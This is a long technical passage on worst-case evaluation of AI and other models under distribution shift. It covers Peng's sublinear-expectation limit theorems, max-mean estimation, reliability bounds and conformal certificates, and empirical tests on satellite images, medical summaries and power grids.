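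Unlike ordinary independence, this kind depends on order. Suppose the accounting firm tosses a fair coin before a customer's next request. If the request fails, the firm pays the customer \$100 on heads and receives \$100 from the customer on tails. Here the request is independent of the coin, but the failure rate could still be 5% after heads and 1% after tails, so the firm's highest expected payment is $\tfrac12 \times 5 - \tfrac12 \times 1 = 2$ dollars. If the firm instead tosses the coin after the request, the coin is independent of the request. It is fair whether or not the request failed, so the expected payment is zero. Results in a log are naturally ordered by time, so a sequence is independent and identically distributed if each observation has the same range and is independent of everything before it.

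### Where the running average goes

Let $\bar X_n$ be the mean of the first $n$ observations, and let $\underline\mu$ and $\overline\mu$ be the lower and upper expectations of one observation, here 1% and 5%. Peng's law of large numbers states that

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\overline{\mathbb{E}}\big[\varphi(\bar X_n)\big] = \max_{\underline\mu \le y \le \overline\mu}\varphi(y)$$

for every function $\varphi$ whose slope is bounded. If $\varphi$ measures the distance from the interval between 1% and 5%, the right-hand side is zero, so the running mean moves into the interval however the daily rates behave. If $\varphi$ is a narrow peak of height 1 at 2%, the right-hand side is 1, so some sequence of daily rates takes the mean to 2%. The same is true of every other point in the interval, and the theorem doesn't make any of them more likely than the rest. Peng calls this limit the maximal distribution.

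The running mean may also never settle. Suppose the assistant alternates between periods at 1% and periods at 5%, each ten times as long as the one before. The running mean then swings between about 1.4% and 4.6% forever. Fang and colleagues prove that, when the upper and lower means differ, the running mean does not converge in the strong sense to any single random quantity. But its long-run highs and lows lie between $\underline\mu$ and $\overline\mu$ with probability 1 under every distribution in the set, according to a stronger version of the law that Cui and Chen cite.

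Fang and colleagues also prove how fast the mean approaches the interval. If $d(\bar X_n)$ is its distance from the interval and $\overline\sigma^2$ is the largest possible variance of one observation, then

$$\overline{\mathbb{E}}\big[d(\bar X_n)^2\big] \le \frac{2\big[\overline\sigma^2 + (\overline\mu-\underline\mu)^2\big]}{n}$$

For failure rates between 1% and 5%, $\overline\sigma^2$ is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. After 10,000 requests, the root-mean-square distance from the interval is at most about 0.3 percentage points.

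*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Maximal Distribution under Sublinear Expectation* (Li, Liu and Lu, 2023) gives a tighter bound, $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X_1^2]/n$. It gives 0.22 points, about the same as the ordinary standard error at a constant rate of 5%. To prove the bound, let $S_n$ be the total of the first $n$ losses and $P$ the closest point to it between $n\underline\mu$ and $n\overline\mu$. Given the past, the next loss has some mean $m$ between $\underline\mu$ and $\overline\mu$, so $P+m$ lies in the interval for $n+1$ losses. The new total is therefore at most $|(S_n - P) + (X_{n+1} - m)|$ from that interval. When we square this, the cross term has mean zero, so each step adds at most the variance of the next loss to the expected squared distance, and that variance is at most $\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X_1^2]$. After $n$ steps the expected squared distance is at most $n\,\overline{\mathbb{E}}[X_1^2]$,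 and dividing by $n^2$ gives the bound for the mean.

More data only reduce how far the observed failure rate can fall outside the interval. With a million requests, that distance is at most about 0.02 percentage points, but the interval is still 4 points wide. So an evaluator who knows only the exact range can't forecast next year's failure rate more precisely than "1% to 5%". One who also knows that a bad day comes once a week can forecast the ordinary average, 1.6%.

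### The central limit theorem with uncertain variance

Peng's central limit theorem covers the case where the mean $\mu$ is known but the variance can change between $\underline\sigma^2$ and $\overline\sigma^2$ at each step. Here $\sqrt n(\bar X_n-\mu)$ approaches the G-normal distribution instead of the normal distribution of the classical theorem. The G-normal distribution is a family of distributions with its own worst-case expectation, which a modified heat equation gives for any function $\varphi$. The ordinary heat equation smooths $\varphi$ at a constant speed set by the variance, while the modified one uses the largest variance wherever the current curve bends upwards and the smallest wherever it bends downwards. If $\varphi$ bends upwards everywhere, the worst-case expectation is the same as under an ordinary normal distribution with the largest variance, and Fang and colleagues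 show that the error shrinks at least as fast as $(\log n)/\sqrt n$.

For the chance of exceeding a threshold $c \ge 0$, the limit has a simple form:

$$\sup P\big(\sqrt n(\bar X_n-\mu) > c\big) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{2\overline\sigma}{\overline\sigma+\underline\sigma}\Big[1-\Phi\big(c/\overline\sigma\big)\Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The factor in front lies between 1 and 2, so a changing variance can at most double the chance that a constant variance of $\overline\sigma^2$ would give. The worst case requires a high variance while the running total is below the threshold and a low variance once it is above.

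For right-or-wrong losses, this theorem adds nothing to the classical one, because if the failure rate is known to be $p$ at every step, the variance is fixed at $p(1-p)$. The theorem matters for losses of different sizes, such as the dollar cost of each mistake in a tax return.

### The max-mean estimator

An evaluator with a log of results usually doesn't know $\underline\mu$ and $\overline\mu$, but can estimate them by dividing the log into $k$ consecutive blocks of $n$ results and averaging each block. The highest block average estimates $\overline\mu$, and the lowest estimates $\underline\mu$. Cui and Chen also use the highest block average, which is called the max-mean estimator.

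*Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Maximal Distribution* (Jin and Peng, 2016) supports this estimator by proving that the maximum of the block averages is the largest unbiased estimator of the upper mean $\overline\mu$. It treats the block averages as draws from a maximal distribution, which is the limit that the law of large numbers gives as the blocks grow. "Unbiased" here means that the estimator's upper expectation equals $\overline\mu$, whatever the interval is. An unbiased estimator therefore can't exceed $\overline\mu$ on any data that the interval allows. For any set of block averages, one possible interval runs exactly from the lowest to the highest, so no unbiased estimator can give more than the highest.

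This result is weaker than it sounds. Jin and Peng's unbiased estimator only has to be right on average under the distribution that makes its expected value highest, rather than under the true distribution, as in ordinary statistics. The plain average of the whole log also meets this requirement, because every block could have run at 5%. Li, Liu and Lu reach Jin and Peng's estimator by looking for the narrowest interval that makes the observed block averages possible, which runs from the lowest average to the highest.

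The error guarantees are also one-sided. Fang and colleagues bound the expected squared overshoot above $\overline\mu$ by a constant times $k/n$, so the overshoot vanishes if the blocks grow much faster than their number. They give no such bound for estimates that are too low, and none is possible without further assumptions. If a log contains only good days, the highest average will be about 1% however long the log is. Cui and Chen prove that the estimate converges to the upper mean "with probability 1 under capacity", but for this it is enough that the estimate converges under one distribution in the set, such as the one in which every day is as bad as possible.

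The choice of block length can change the worst block's failure rate by a factor of three or more. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 requests every day and fails on 5% of them one day a week and on 1% the other six days. Daily blocks can reveal the bad days, but every weekly block contains one bad day and six good ones, so its true failure rate is $(5 + 6 \times 1)/7$, or about 1.6%.

| Block length | Requests per block | Highest true rate | Estimate, on average |
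|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 42 | 5% | 19% |
| One day | 1,000 | 5% | 6.6% |
| One week | 7,000 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Four weeks | 28,000 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Whole year | 364,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The right-hand column includes sampling noise, which pushes up the maximum of many estimates. With hourly blocks, noise adds far more to the maximum than the real difference between days does. Longer blocks reduce the noise, but they also average bad days together with good ones.

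The right block length depends on the purpose. If the firm wants enough staff to handle complaints on the worst day, it needs the daily maximum. If it wants to budget for a year's refunds and the weekly pattern continues, the plain average is the better forecast, and the daily maximum would overstate the cost about fourfold.

Fixed blocks can also understate a bad period that crosses a boundary. If the rate is 5% from Thursday to the following Wednesday and 1% otherwise, the highest average over Monday-to-Sunday blocks is 3.3%. Moving blocks start at every observation, so one of them covers exactly the bad week. But the maximum is then taken over more averages, so noise can inflate it more.

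### Applications in finance and statistics

None of the work cited here uses these methods to evaluate a deployed AI system. Most applications are in finance, where long, time-ordered records are easy to get.

Peng, Yang and Yao (2018), in *Improving Value-at-Risk prediction under model uncertainty*, used the G-normal distribution to predict value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a given share of days, such as 1%. Their predictor, G-VaR, calculates the variance of returns in moving blocks over a history of fixed length. It uses the highest and lowest variances as $\overline\sigma^2$ and $\underline\sigma^2$ in the G-normal formula, which gives the loss threshold for the next day. The table compares G-VaR with three versions of AR-GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility, on the NASDAQ index from 1971 to 2001, each using a history of 1,000 days. A violation is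 a day with a loss beyond the threshold, and a good predictor's share of violations should match the target share.

| Target | G-VaR | AR-GARCH, normal | AR-GARCH, skewed t | Skewed t with extreme-value theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 2.23% | 1.20% | 0.97% |
| 2.5% | 2.51% | 3.92% | 2.72% | 2.47% |
| 5% | 5.03% | 6.21% | 5.12% | 5.06% |

G-VaR comes closest to all three target violation rates, but the comparison favours it because the researchers chose its block lengths using the same series. They tried different lengths and kept those that brought the violation rate to the target, which were 350 days for the 1% target, 650 for 2.5% and 900 for 5%. They did the same for the S&P 500, but couldn't find a block length that worked for the Chinese CSI 300 index. A real worst-case threshold should produce fewer violations than the target whenever markets are calmer than the worst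 case. G-VaR hits the target almost exactly because the researchers tuned it to do so, which makes it closer to a calibrated forecast than to a worst-case bound.

The threshold formula also leads to a significance test that resists one form of cheating. In *A robust and p-hacking-proof significance test under variance uncertainty* (Li, Yang and Yao, 2025), an experimenter wants to show that a drug's mean effect is above some value when it isn't. The experimenter has two sources of data with the same mean but different variances, and picks one at each step after seeing the results so far. The best strategy is to use the noisier source while the results fall short of significance and the steadier one once they reach it. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, the formula predicts that a conventional test at the 5% level will give a false positive at least 6.7% of the time. If the steadier source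 varies much less than the other, the rate approaches 10%.

The robust test raises the critical value, in this case from 1.645 to about 1.78. In 5,000 simulated experiments at each of 12 sample sizes from 50 to 1,000, the conventional test gave false positives in 6.7% to 7.8% of cases and the robust test in 3.6% to 4.6%. When the experimenter aimed the strategy at the robust test instead, that test's false positive rate was 4.7% to 5.2%. The robust test is less likely to detect a real effect when the effect and the sample are both small. The simulations assumed that the tester knows both variances. The test protects against selective choice of data points only when the sample size is fixed, so an experimenter can still cheat by stopping data collection as soon as the result looks good.

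### Applications in machine learning

*Prediction of high-frequency futures return directions based on the mean uncertainty classification* (Ying Peng, Yifan Zhang and Xin Wang, 2025) applies the idea of an uncertain mean to classification. It predicts whether the price of a Chinese futures contract will rise unusually fast over the next five seconds, which happened in only about 5% of cases. The method fits an ordinary logistic regression, then adds a constant to the log-odds of a rise, chosen so that the highest block average of the prediction errors is zero. It predicts a rise if the adjusted probability is above one half.

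For gold, this method caught 70% of the rises, while plain logistic regression caught about 1% and a version trained with extra synthetic examples of rises caught 60%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on rises and on other cases, was 57.7% for this method and 57.6% for the version with synthetic examples. A support vector machine with the same adjustment caught 87% of the rises for tin, but its balanced accuracy of 52.3% was below the 53.7% from discarding some of the common cases. On 12 of the 15 contracts, both adjusted classifiers earned more per trade on predicted rises than the conventional methods of the same type. The adjusted logistic regression's returns ranged from about 0.0001% to 0.01% per trade before trading costs.

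Adding a constant to the log-odds and comparing the resulting probability with one half is the same as lowering the original classifier's threshold. Much of the gain over plain logistic regression may come from this lower threshold, which an engineer could choose by ordinary tuning. The study did not compare the method with logistic regression that had a tuned threshold.

Cui and Chen tested whether choosing by the worst block average gives better results on later data. They picked portfolios from 30 large US stocks, using the previous 30 days of returns each time, and measured the average utility (higher is better) over 50 later five-day periods. Choosing by the worst of six blocks gave 0.750, choosing by the plain average gave 0.722, and an established robust method, which limits the mean and covariance of the returns, gave 0.637. The plain average therefore achieved about three quarters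 of the six-block method's improvement over the established method. Cui and Chen also trained a small recurrent neural network to predict stock-market volatility. Its mean error on later data fell about 5%, from 0.0362 with one block to 0.0343 with six, but the test covered only 25 three-month sequences.

The application closest to mainstream AI is *Nonlinear Monte Carlo Method for Imbalanced Data Learning* (Shen, Xu and Xue, 2020), which trains image classifiers to minimise the highest average loss over subgroups of each training batch. For seven rare traits, such as baldness and eyeglasses, in a collection of celebrity photographs, the method raised a standard network's average F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) from 66% to 86%. Giving rare cases more weight in the loss raised it to only 77%. But the method worked best when half of the subgroups came from the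 rare class, so it also rebalanced the training data. The experiment compares training methods and doesn't test whether the highest subgroup loss predicts how a finished classifier will perform after deployment.

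## What a worst-case score guarantees

If the deployment distribution belongs to the ambiguity set, a system's expected loss after deployment is at most its worst-case score. This follows directly from the definition:

$$Q \in \mathcal{Q} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_Q[X] \le \overline{\mathbb{E}}[X]$$

An evaluator can only estimate the score, so in practice the guarantee uses an upper confidence limit. Model A's worst-case estimate from 1,000 tests has a standard error of about 0.85 percentage points. If the estimate equals the true value of 4.4%, the one-sided 95% limit is about 5.8%. The 95% accounts only for random variation in the draw of test cases. The deployment distribution could still lie outside the set, and the test data contain no information about how likely that is.

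The test average gives the same guarantee for a set containing only the test distribution. A larger set extends the guarantee to more deployments but raises the limit on expected loss.

The observed failure rate can also exceed the limit by chance, because the guarantee covers only the expected loss. If A's true rate is 4.4% and it receives 10,000 requests, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, so a rate of 4.7% would not be unusual.

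### Where the limits hold for models A and B

In the accounting developer's set, no kind of request could more than double its share, which gave limits of 4.4% for A and 3.2% for B. The table compares these limits with the failure rates in five possible deployments. Each mix shows the shares of look-ups, drafting and tax questions, in that order.

| Deployment | In the set? | A fails on (limit 4.4%) | B fails on (limit 3.2%) |
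|---|---|---|---|
| 70/25/5, as in the test | Yes | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 40/50/10 | Yes | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| 85/0/15 | No | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 40/30/30 | No | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 40/50/10, tax failures doubled | No | 6.4% | 3.7% |

At 40/50/10, both models are exactly at their limits. At 40/30/30, tax questions are six times as common as in the test, and A fails on 7.6% of requests, above its limit of 4.4%. B exceeds its limit by only 0.4 points. In the bottom row, the shares stay within bounds, but both models fail twice as often on tax questions. The guarantee doesn't apply there because the set holds those failure rates fixed.

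A model can stay within the limit even on a distribution outside the set. At 85/0/15, tax questions have tripled, yet A stays below 4.4% because it does so well on look-ups. The better choice of model still depends on how well worst-case scores rank models on real shifts.

The worst-case score also limits the expected loss on distributions near the set. If moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the deployment distribution's probability to other cases would put it in the set, its expected loss is at most the worst-case score plus $\varepsilon$ times the gap between the highest and lowest loss. For example, moving 20% of requests turns a 40/30/30 deployment mix into 40/50/10, which is in the set. A's failure rates by kind run from 1% to 20%, so A fails on at most $4.4 + 0.2 \times 19 = 8.2$ percent of requests in deployment. The true figure is 7.6%. This bound only helps an evaluator who has some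 idea how large $\varepsilon$ could be.

### A limit on the average allows single disasters

Suppose that mistakes cost different amounts, and that the assistant's average loss is at most \$1 per request under every distribution in the set. By Markov's inequality, the chance of a loss of \$10,000 or more is then at most one in 10,000 per request, because more frequent losses of that size would alone push the average above \$1. But a product with a million requests a month could have a hundred such losses every month without breaking the guarantee.

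In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that flags sentences in a medical document that a language model's summary should have covered but left out. They set its thresholds so that, on average, at most 15% of a document's omissions would go unflagged. Even so, between 56% and 94% of long documents had at least one unflagged omission. The 15% limit is an average across documents, so a doctor can't assume it holds for the patient at hand.

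An evaluator who cares about one kind of disaster can define a separate loss that equals 1 if the disaster happens and 0 otherwise. The worst-case score is then an upper bound on the probability of the disaster under every distribution in the set, but it doesn't rule out any single occurrence.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

Often the disaster has never happened in testing. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent tests is $(1-p)^{3000}$. At $p = 0.1\%$ this is just under 5%, so a developer who sees none can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. If none occur in $n$ tests, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$.

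That limit applies to the test distribution. Let $F$ be the set of cases on which the system fails, and let $r$ be the density ratio. If no case becomes more than $k$ times likelier after deployment, then

$$Q(F) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[r\,\mathbf{1}_F\big] \le k\,P(F)$$

With a density ratio of at most 10, the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. The failure rate would reach 1% if all the failures lay in one tenth of the test traffic and that tenth became all the deployment traffic. To bring the limit back to 0.1%, the developer would need 30,000 tests without a failure.

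If deployment brings kinds of requests that the test distribution ruled out, the failure rate has no limit, because the system might fail on all of them. If the developer can keep such requests to 5% of traffic, the failure rate is at most about 6%, and nearly all of that limit comes from the untested requests.

Reliability engineers have long worked on this problem. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, says one of the main problems of reliability testing is that a result holds only for one "operational profile", the mix of demands on the system. Bishop rescales a worst-case bound according to how much more or less often each segment of the program's code runs under a new profile. In some cases this gives a maximum failure rate for any change of profile. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability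 of failure per demand*, show how to estimate the confidence bound for systems, such as protection systems, whose test profile differs from the profile in use.

When the kinds of demand are known, a simple bound of this type takes only a few lines. Let $n_i$ be the number of tests of kind $i$, all passed, and $p_i$ the true failure rate on that kind. For small rates, the chance of passing every test is about $e^{-\sum_i n_i p_i}$, so with 95% confidence $\sum_i n_i p_i$ is at most 3. If kind $i$ later has share $q_i$, the failure rate in use is

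$$\sum_i q_i p_i = \sum_i \frac{q_i}{n_i}\, n_i p_i \le 3 \max_i \frac{q_i}{n_i}$$

The table applies this to 3,000 failure-free tests of an accounting assistant.

| Shares in use | Limit after 2,100 look-ups, 750 drafting, 150 tax | Limit after 1,000 of each |
|---|---|---|
| 70/25/5 | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| 40/50/10 | 0.20% | 0.15% |
| 40/30/30 | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| Any shares at all | 2.0% | 0.30% |

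Testing in the expected proportions gives the lowest limit if those proportions are right. Testing each kind equally about doubles that limit, but it reduces the limit for an arbitrary mix from 2.0% to 0.30%. Equal testing therefore looks worthwhile for a developer who is unsure of the proportions after deployment.

These limits assume that failure rates within each kind stay the same, that the developer notices every failure, and that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to drop the independence assumption. It builds the assessor's doubts about independence into the prior and derives conservative limits for systems that passed every test.

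### Certificates from old data

A certificate uses a sample of labelled cases to guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the error rate is within a limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study certificates for AI systems that act only on cases where they seem reliable enough and pass the rest to someone else. Giving every group of requests its own certificate with the same limit amounts to a worst-case guarantee over those groups.

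Such guarantees can need a lot of data. If a system is wrong on 5% of the cases it handles and the limit is 10%, an 80% chance of getting a certificate requires 179 handled cases for a single group, or 450 per group for fifty groups. If the system is wrong on 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

The certificates are valid only if the sample comes from the deployment distribution. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They used CLINC, a dataset of requests that a model has to sort by the user's intent, including "out-of-scope" requests that fit none of the known intents. They kept using an old certificate while raising the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%.

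*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) tested a certificate for power grids. Grid operators need to know whether the loss of any one line would overload another. Simulating every possible outage takes too long, so operators use a quick approximation to score each outage for danger and fully simulate only those above a threshold. Manoharan set the threshold on historical data so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload, then put three standard test grids under heavier load.

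Conformal prediction, a popular source of certificates, replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an image classifier with 1,000 labels. Each label's score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives it. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the correct labels' scores on 1,000 calibration images, and the set for a new image contains every label that scores at or below it. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the right label, this limits the expected loss to 10%. Long and colleagues calibrated on clean photographs and tested on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. They also predicted vehicles' positions six seconds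 ahead, calibrating on vehicles that drove straight and testing on vehicles that turned.

Bedi and colleagues applied the omission thresholds from each of their five document collections, unchanged, to the other four, for a total of 20 transfers. The table shows the combined results.

| Study | What changed | Error limit | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priye and colleagues | More out-of-scope requests | 10% | 24.7% |
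| Manoharan | Heavier load | 15% | 50% to 86% on two grids, within the limit on the third |
| Long and colleagues, images | Gaussian noise, mildest to most severe | 10% | 13% to 50% |
| Long and colleagues, vehicles | Turning instead of straight | 10% | 33% |
| Bedi and colleagues | Different type of document | 15% | Within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers, 15.5% in the other |

The grid failures are a case of conditional shift, because the same danger score meant a much higher chance of overload when the load was heavy. On the largest grid, 97% of the outages in a group that all caused overloads had scores indicating no overload. Manoharan tried a method that keeps adjusting the threshold as results come in, but it couldn't get the overload rate there below about 50%, because no threshold can separate dangerous outages from safe ones with the same score.

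The medical thresholds held up because they started well below the 15% limit. Each left only 2% to 10% of omissions unflagged on its own collection, and this margin absorbed most of the change. The formal guarantee doesn't apply to any of the 20 transfers. Bedi and colleagues' other check, for statements in the summary that the source doesn't support, had a smaller margin. On a set of hospital discharge summaries, about 13% of documents contained an unflagged unsupported statement, also against a limit of 15%. The figure rose to 17.5% when the researchers calibrated on the short documents and tested on the long ones.

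### Repairing a certificate with new data

When only the proportions of the labels change, reweighting the old cases can restore the guarantee. Using weights based on the exact new share of out-of-scope requests, Priye and colleagues raised precision (the share of handled cases that the system gets right) from 75.3% to 93.5%, above the 90% target, but the system then handled only 45.5% of requests. When they estimated the weights from data, the system handled 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

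Reweighting can't repair a conditional shift. The researchers created one by turning some of the model's confident correct answers into errors and leaving the requests unchanged. Every density ratio for the requests was then 1, so the weights changed nothing. New labels helped at a severity of 5%, where precision recovered to 91.3% and the system handled 51.7% of requests. At 10%, the procedure granted no certificates, which is at least safe because the system passes every request on instead of making uncertified decisions.

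Noticing a problem also takes time. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic, and it detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. The system would have handled many requests before anyone knew the certificate was invalid.

Manoharan's solution is to collect fresh labels for each new state of the grid. The operator fully simulates a random sample of the current outages and uses the results to set the threshold. The sample comes from the same outages that the certificate covers, so the ambiguity set needs only one distribution, and the guarantee holds however much the grid has changed. If the quick approximation is poor, the operator has to simulate more outages, but the certificate remains valid. By the same reasoning as for 3,000 tests without a failure, 15 sampled outages without an overload are enough to certify a 15% limit with 90%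 confidence.

With this audit, at most about 1% of the skipped outages caused overloads on any of the three grids, and the operator saved 29% to 75% of the simulations. The savings shrank when Manoharan replaced the grid's usual dispatch rule with a controller that minimises cost and ignores outages. With that controller, 61% of outages caused overloads, up from 30%. A threshold from the old rule let through 16.6%, slightly over the limit. The audit kept the rate to 4.3% but needed 84% of the simulations.

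The audit relies on a simulator that returns the right answer within milliseconds. For the accounting assistant, somebody would have to check a random sample of current replies by hand, and the certificate would be no more recent than the latest checks. The certificate would also still limit only a rate, so if an operator skips 100 outages under a 15% limit, as many as 15 could cause an overload.

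### Paying for coverage with wider margins

Without fresh labels, the remaining option is to leave a margin large enough to cover the shift. Margins have drawbacks, even when they are unintended. In the three collections with the longest documents, Bedi and colleagues' tool flagged 62% to 72% of the source sentences for review, so a good part of its resilience came from selecting most of the text.

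*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) deliberately builds in the margin. The paper predicts intervals for how well controllers will perform in ten simulated tasks, such as walking or balancing a pole, and aims for 95% of results to fall inside them. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of a fixed distribution of starting states with a limited share of any other distribution. When the starting states came from a different distribution than in calibration, the intervals contained 99% to 100% of results, compared with 91% to 100% for ordinary conformal prediction.

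This comparison is weaker than it looks. The ordinary conformal prediction intervals contained only 93% to 97% of results even without a shift, so the shift seems to have lowered that share only slightly. The robust intervals were also wider in eight of the ten tasks, and about 35 times as wide in the simplest pole-balancing task. Intervals that wide would contain more results even if they weren't derived from ambiguity sets.

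Long and colleagues' image experiments show more clearly what the margin buys. Their ambiguity set lets every score move by up to $\eta$ and lets a fraction $\rho$ of the scores move anywhere. If $F_P(t)$ is the share of scores at or below $t$ under the calibration distribution, then for every $Q$ in the set

$$F_Q(t+\eta) \ge F_P(t) - \rho$$

To cover 90% of new images, the threshold must therefore cover $90\% + \rho$ of the old ones, plus an allowance for sampling error, and then be raised by $\eta$. With $\rho = 0.02$, $\eta = 0.002$ and 1,000 calibration images, the robust threshold is roughly the 95.4th percentile plus 0.002.

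On images with mild motion blur, the ordinary method's sets contained the right label 87.4% of the time and typically held about two labels. The robust method reached 96.0% with a median of about seven labels out of 1,000, which is still usable for many purposes. Another robust method allows for sampling error by adding 0.02 to the threshold instead of raising the percentile. It reached 96.7%, but in 34% of trials its threshold was above 1, the highest score a label can have, so it returned all 1,000 labels, which always include the right one but are useless as an answer. At the highest severity, this method met the 90% target in roughly 40% of trials, more than any other method, but only because it returned these useless sets.

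Vehicle positions have no such upper limit, so the margin grows. The ordinary method's circle around the predicted position had a radius of 20 metres and contained the true position of a turning vehicle 67% of the time. The two robust methods reached 94% and 97% with radii of 33 and 37 metres.

All of these tests required someone to choose the size of the set. For the images, Long and colleagues chose $\rho$ and $\eta$ so that a simpler robust method would reach 90% coverage at the mildest severity, which was possible because they already had the corrupted images. As the corruption got worse, it exceeded what those values allowed for, and all the methods deteriorated. An evaluator who sets the size before deployment has no shifted data to tune it on, and needs another way to establish that the deployment distribution lies in the set.

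## Tests on real shifts in medicine, satellite images, sensors and tables

Only data from the new conditions can show whether a score predicted the loss or ranked the models correctly. Few studies directly compare the average and the worst case. Of those described here, only one, on satellite images, calculated both scores for several models and then tested those models on later data. The others lack the later data, the worst-case score or a second model. Researchers who computed a worst case often already knew what had changed when they chose the set of distributions.

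### Satellite images from 2002 to 2018

Li and colleagues used models that classify satellite images into 62 uses of land or buildings. They computed both scores on 11,483 images from 2002–2013 and then tested the models on 22,108 images from 2016–2018. The loss was cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right category. A confident mistake therefore adds much more to the loss than a hesitant one.

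The four models are now several generations old. Three learned general image features from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, before training on the satellite images. Of these, DenseNet ERM and DPN-68 are ordinary networks, while DenseNet IRM was trained with an extra penalty meant to make its features work equally well everywhere. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. The parameters of CLIP WiSE-FT are a weighted average of the original CLIP (60%) and a version trained further on the satellite images (40%).

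| Model | Average loss, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 2.84 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 3.50 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 2.94 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 3.55 | 53% | 31% |

On the old images, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-case loss over subpopulations defined by place, year and cloud cover, and its lead grew as the subpopulations got smaller. CLIP WiSE-FT also had the lowest loss and highest accuracy on the later images, so choosing by worst-case loss gave the better model.

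However, average loss would have led to the same choice if the researchers hadn't altered CLIP WiSE-FT. Its original average loss was about 1.6, well below DenseNet IRM's 2.44. They rescaled its probabilities until its average loss matched that of the worst competitor, to test whether the worst-case score would still pick it out. The experiment shows that a worst-case score can detect a difference that someone has removed from the average, but not that a developer who used the average would have chosen badly. Average accuracy, which the rescaling doesn't affect, correctly predicted that DenseNet IRM would finish last on later accuracy, but it couldn't separate the other three models.

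A second comparison pairs two weaker ImageNet models with two other CLIP mixtures of similar accuracy. It gives numbers for the worst case, defined here as the worst 10% of the population.

| Model | Average loss before | Worst-case loss before | Average loss after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-24 | 2.84 | 3.47 | 2.85 | 47% | 45% |
| CLIP WiSE-27 | 3.07 | 3.54 | 3.08 | 51% | 48% |
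| ResNet-18 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 3.36 | 48% | 40% |
| VGG-11 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 3.68 | 51% | 45% |

The worst-case score ranked all four models correctly by later loss, while the average ranked CLIP WiSE-27 last when it finished second. But the average was closer to the later loss for every model. It was too low by at most 0.62, whereas the worst-case score, though a valid upper limit, was too high by 0.46 to 2.39.

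The worst-case score here partly measures overconfidence. A model that gave all 62 categories equal probability would have a loss of $\ln 62$, or about 4.1, on every image and therefore under every distribution. This model would have a lower worst-case loss than both ResNet-18 and VGG-11. The rescaling probably helped CLIP WiSE-FT in the same way, by making its probabilities more even. In Africa it was wrong on 62% of images, up from 39% on the old ones, yet its loss was only 3.08, up from 2.78. Its advantage in worst-case loss may therefore come partly from the rescaling, though its advantage in later accuracy is real.

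The researchers also knew what kind of shift to expect. The dataset's designers had split it by time and place to test these changes, and time and place were among the attributes that defined the subpopulations. None of the 2025 and 2026 work cited here repeats the comparison with newer models.

### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for the average comes partly from the same satellite images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy after a shift. When they rescaled both axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

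| Shift | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| New test set collected in the same way as ImageNet's | 219 | 0.996 |
| Small photographs with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

For the satellite images, later accuracy was measured in each model's worst region, so the test average predicted even a worst-group result without anyone computing a worst case beforehand. But the line gives the same prediction for models with the same average. CLIP WiSE-FT and DenseNet ERM both had 61% accuracy on the old images, and their later worst-region accuracies differed by three points.

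The line also lies below the diagonal, so the test average usually overstates later accuracy even when it ranks the models correctly. *Data Curation Matters*, a study of tabular data, explains how to correct for this by using the line to predict a new model's accuracy on shifted data. But finding the line requires testing some models on shifted data, so before the first deployment the test average can rank models but can't predict how accurate they will be.

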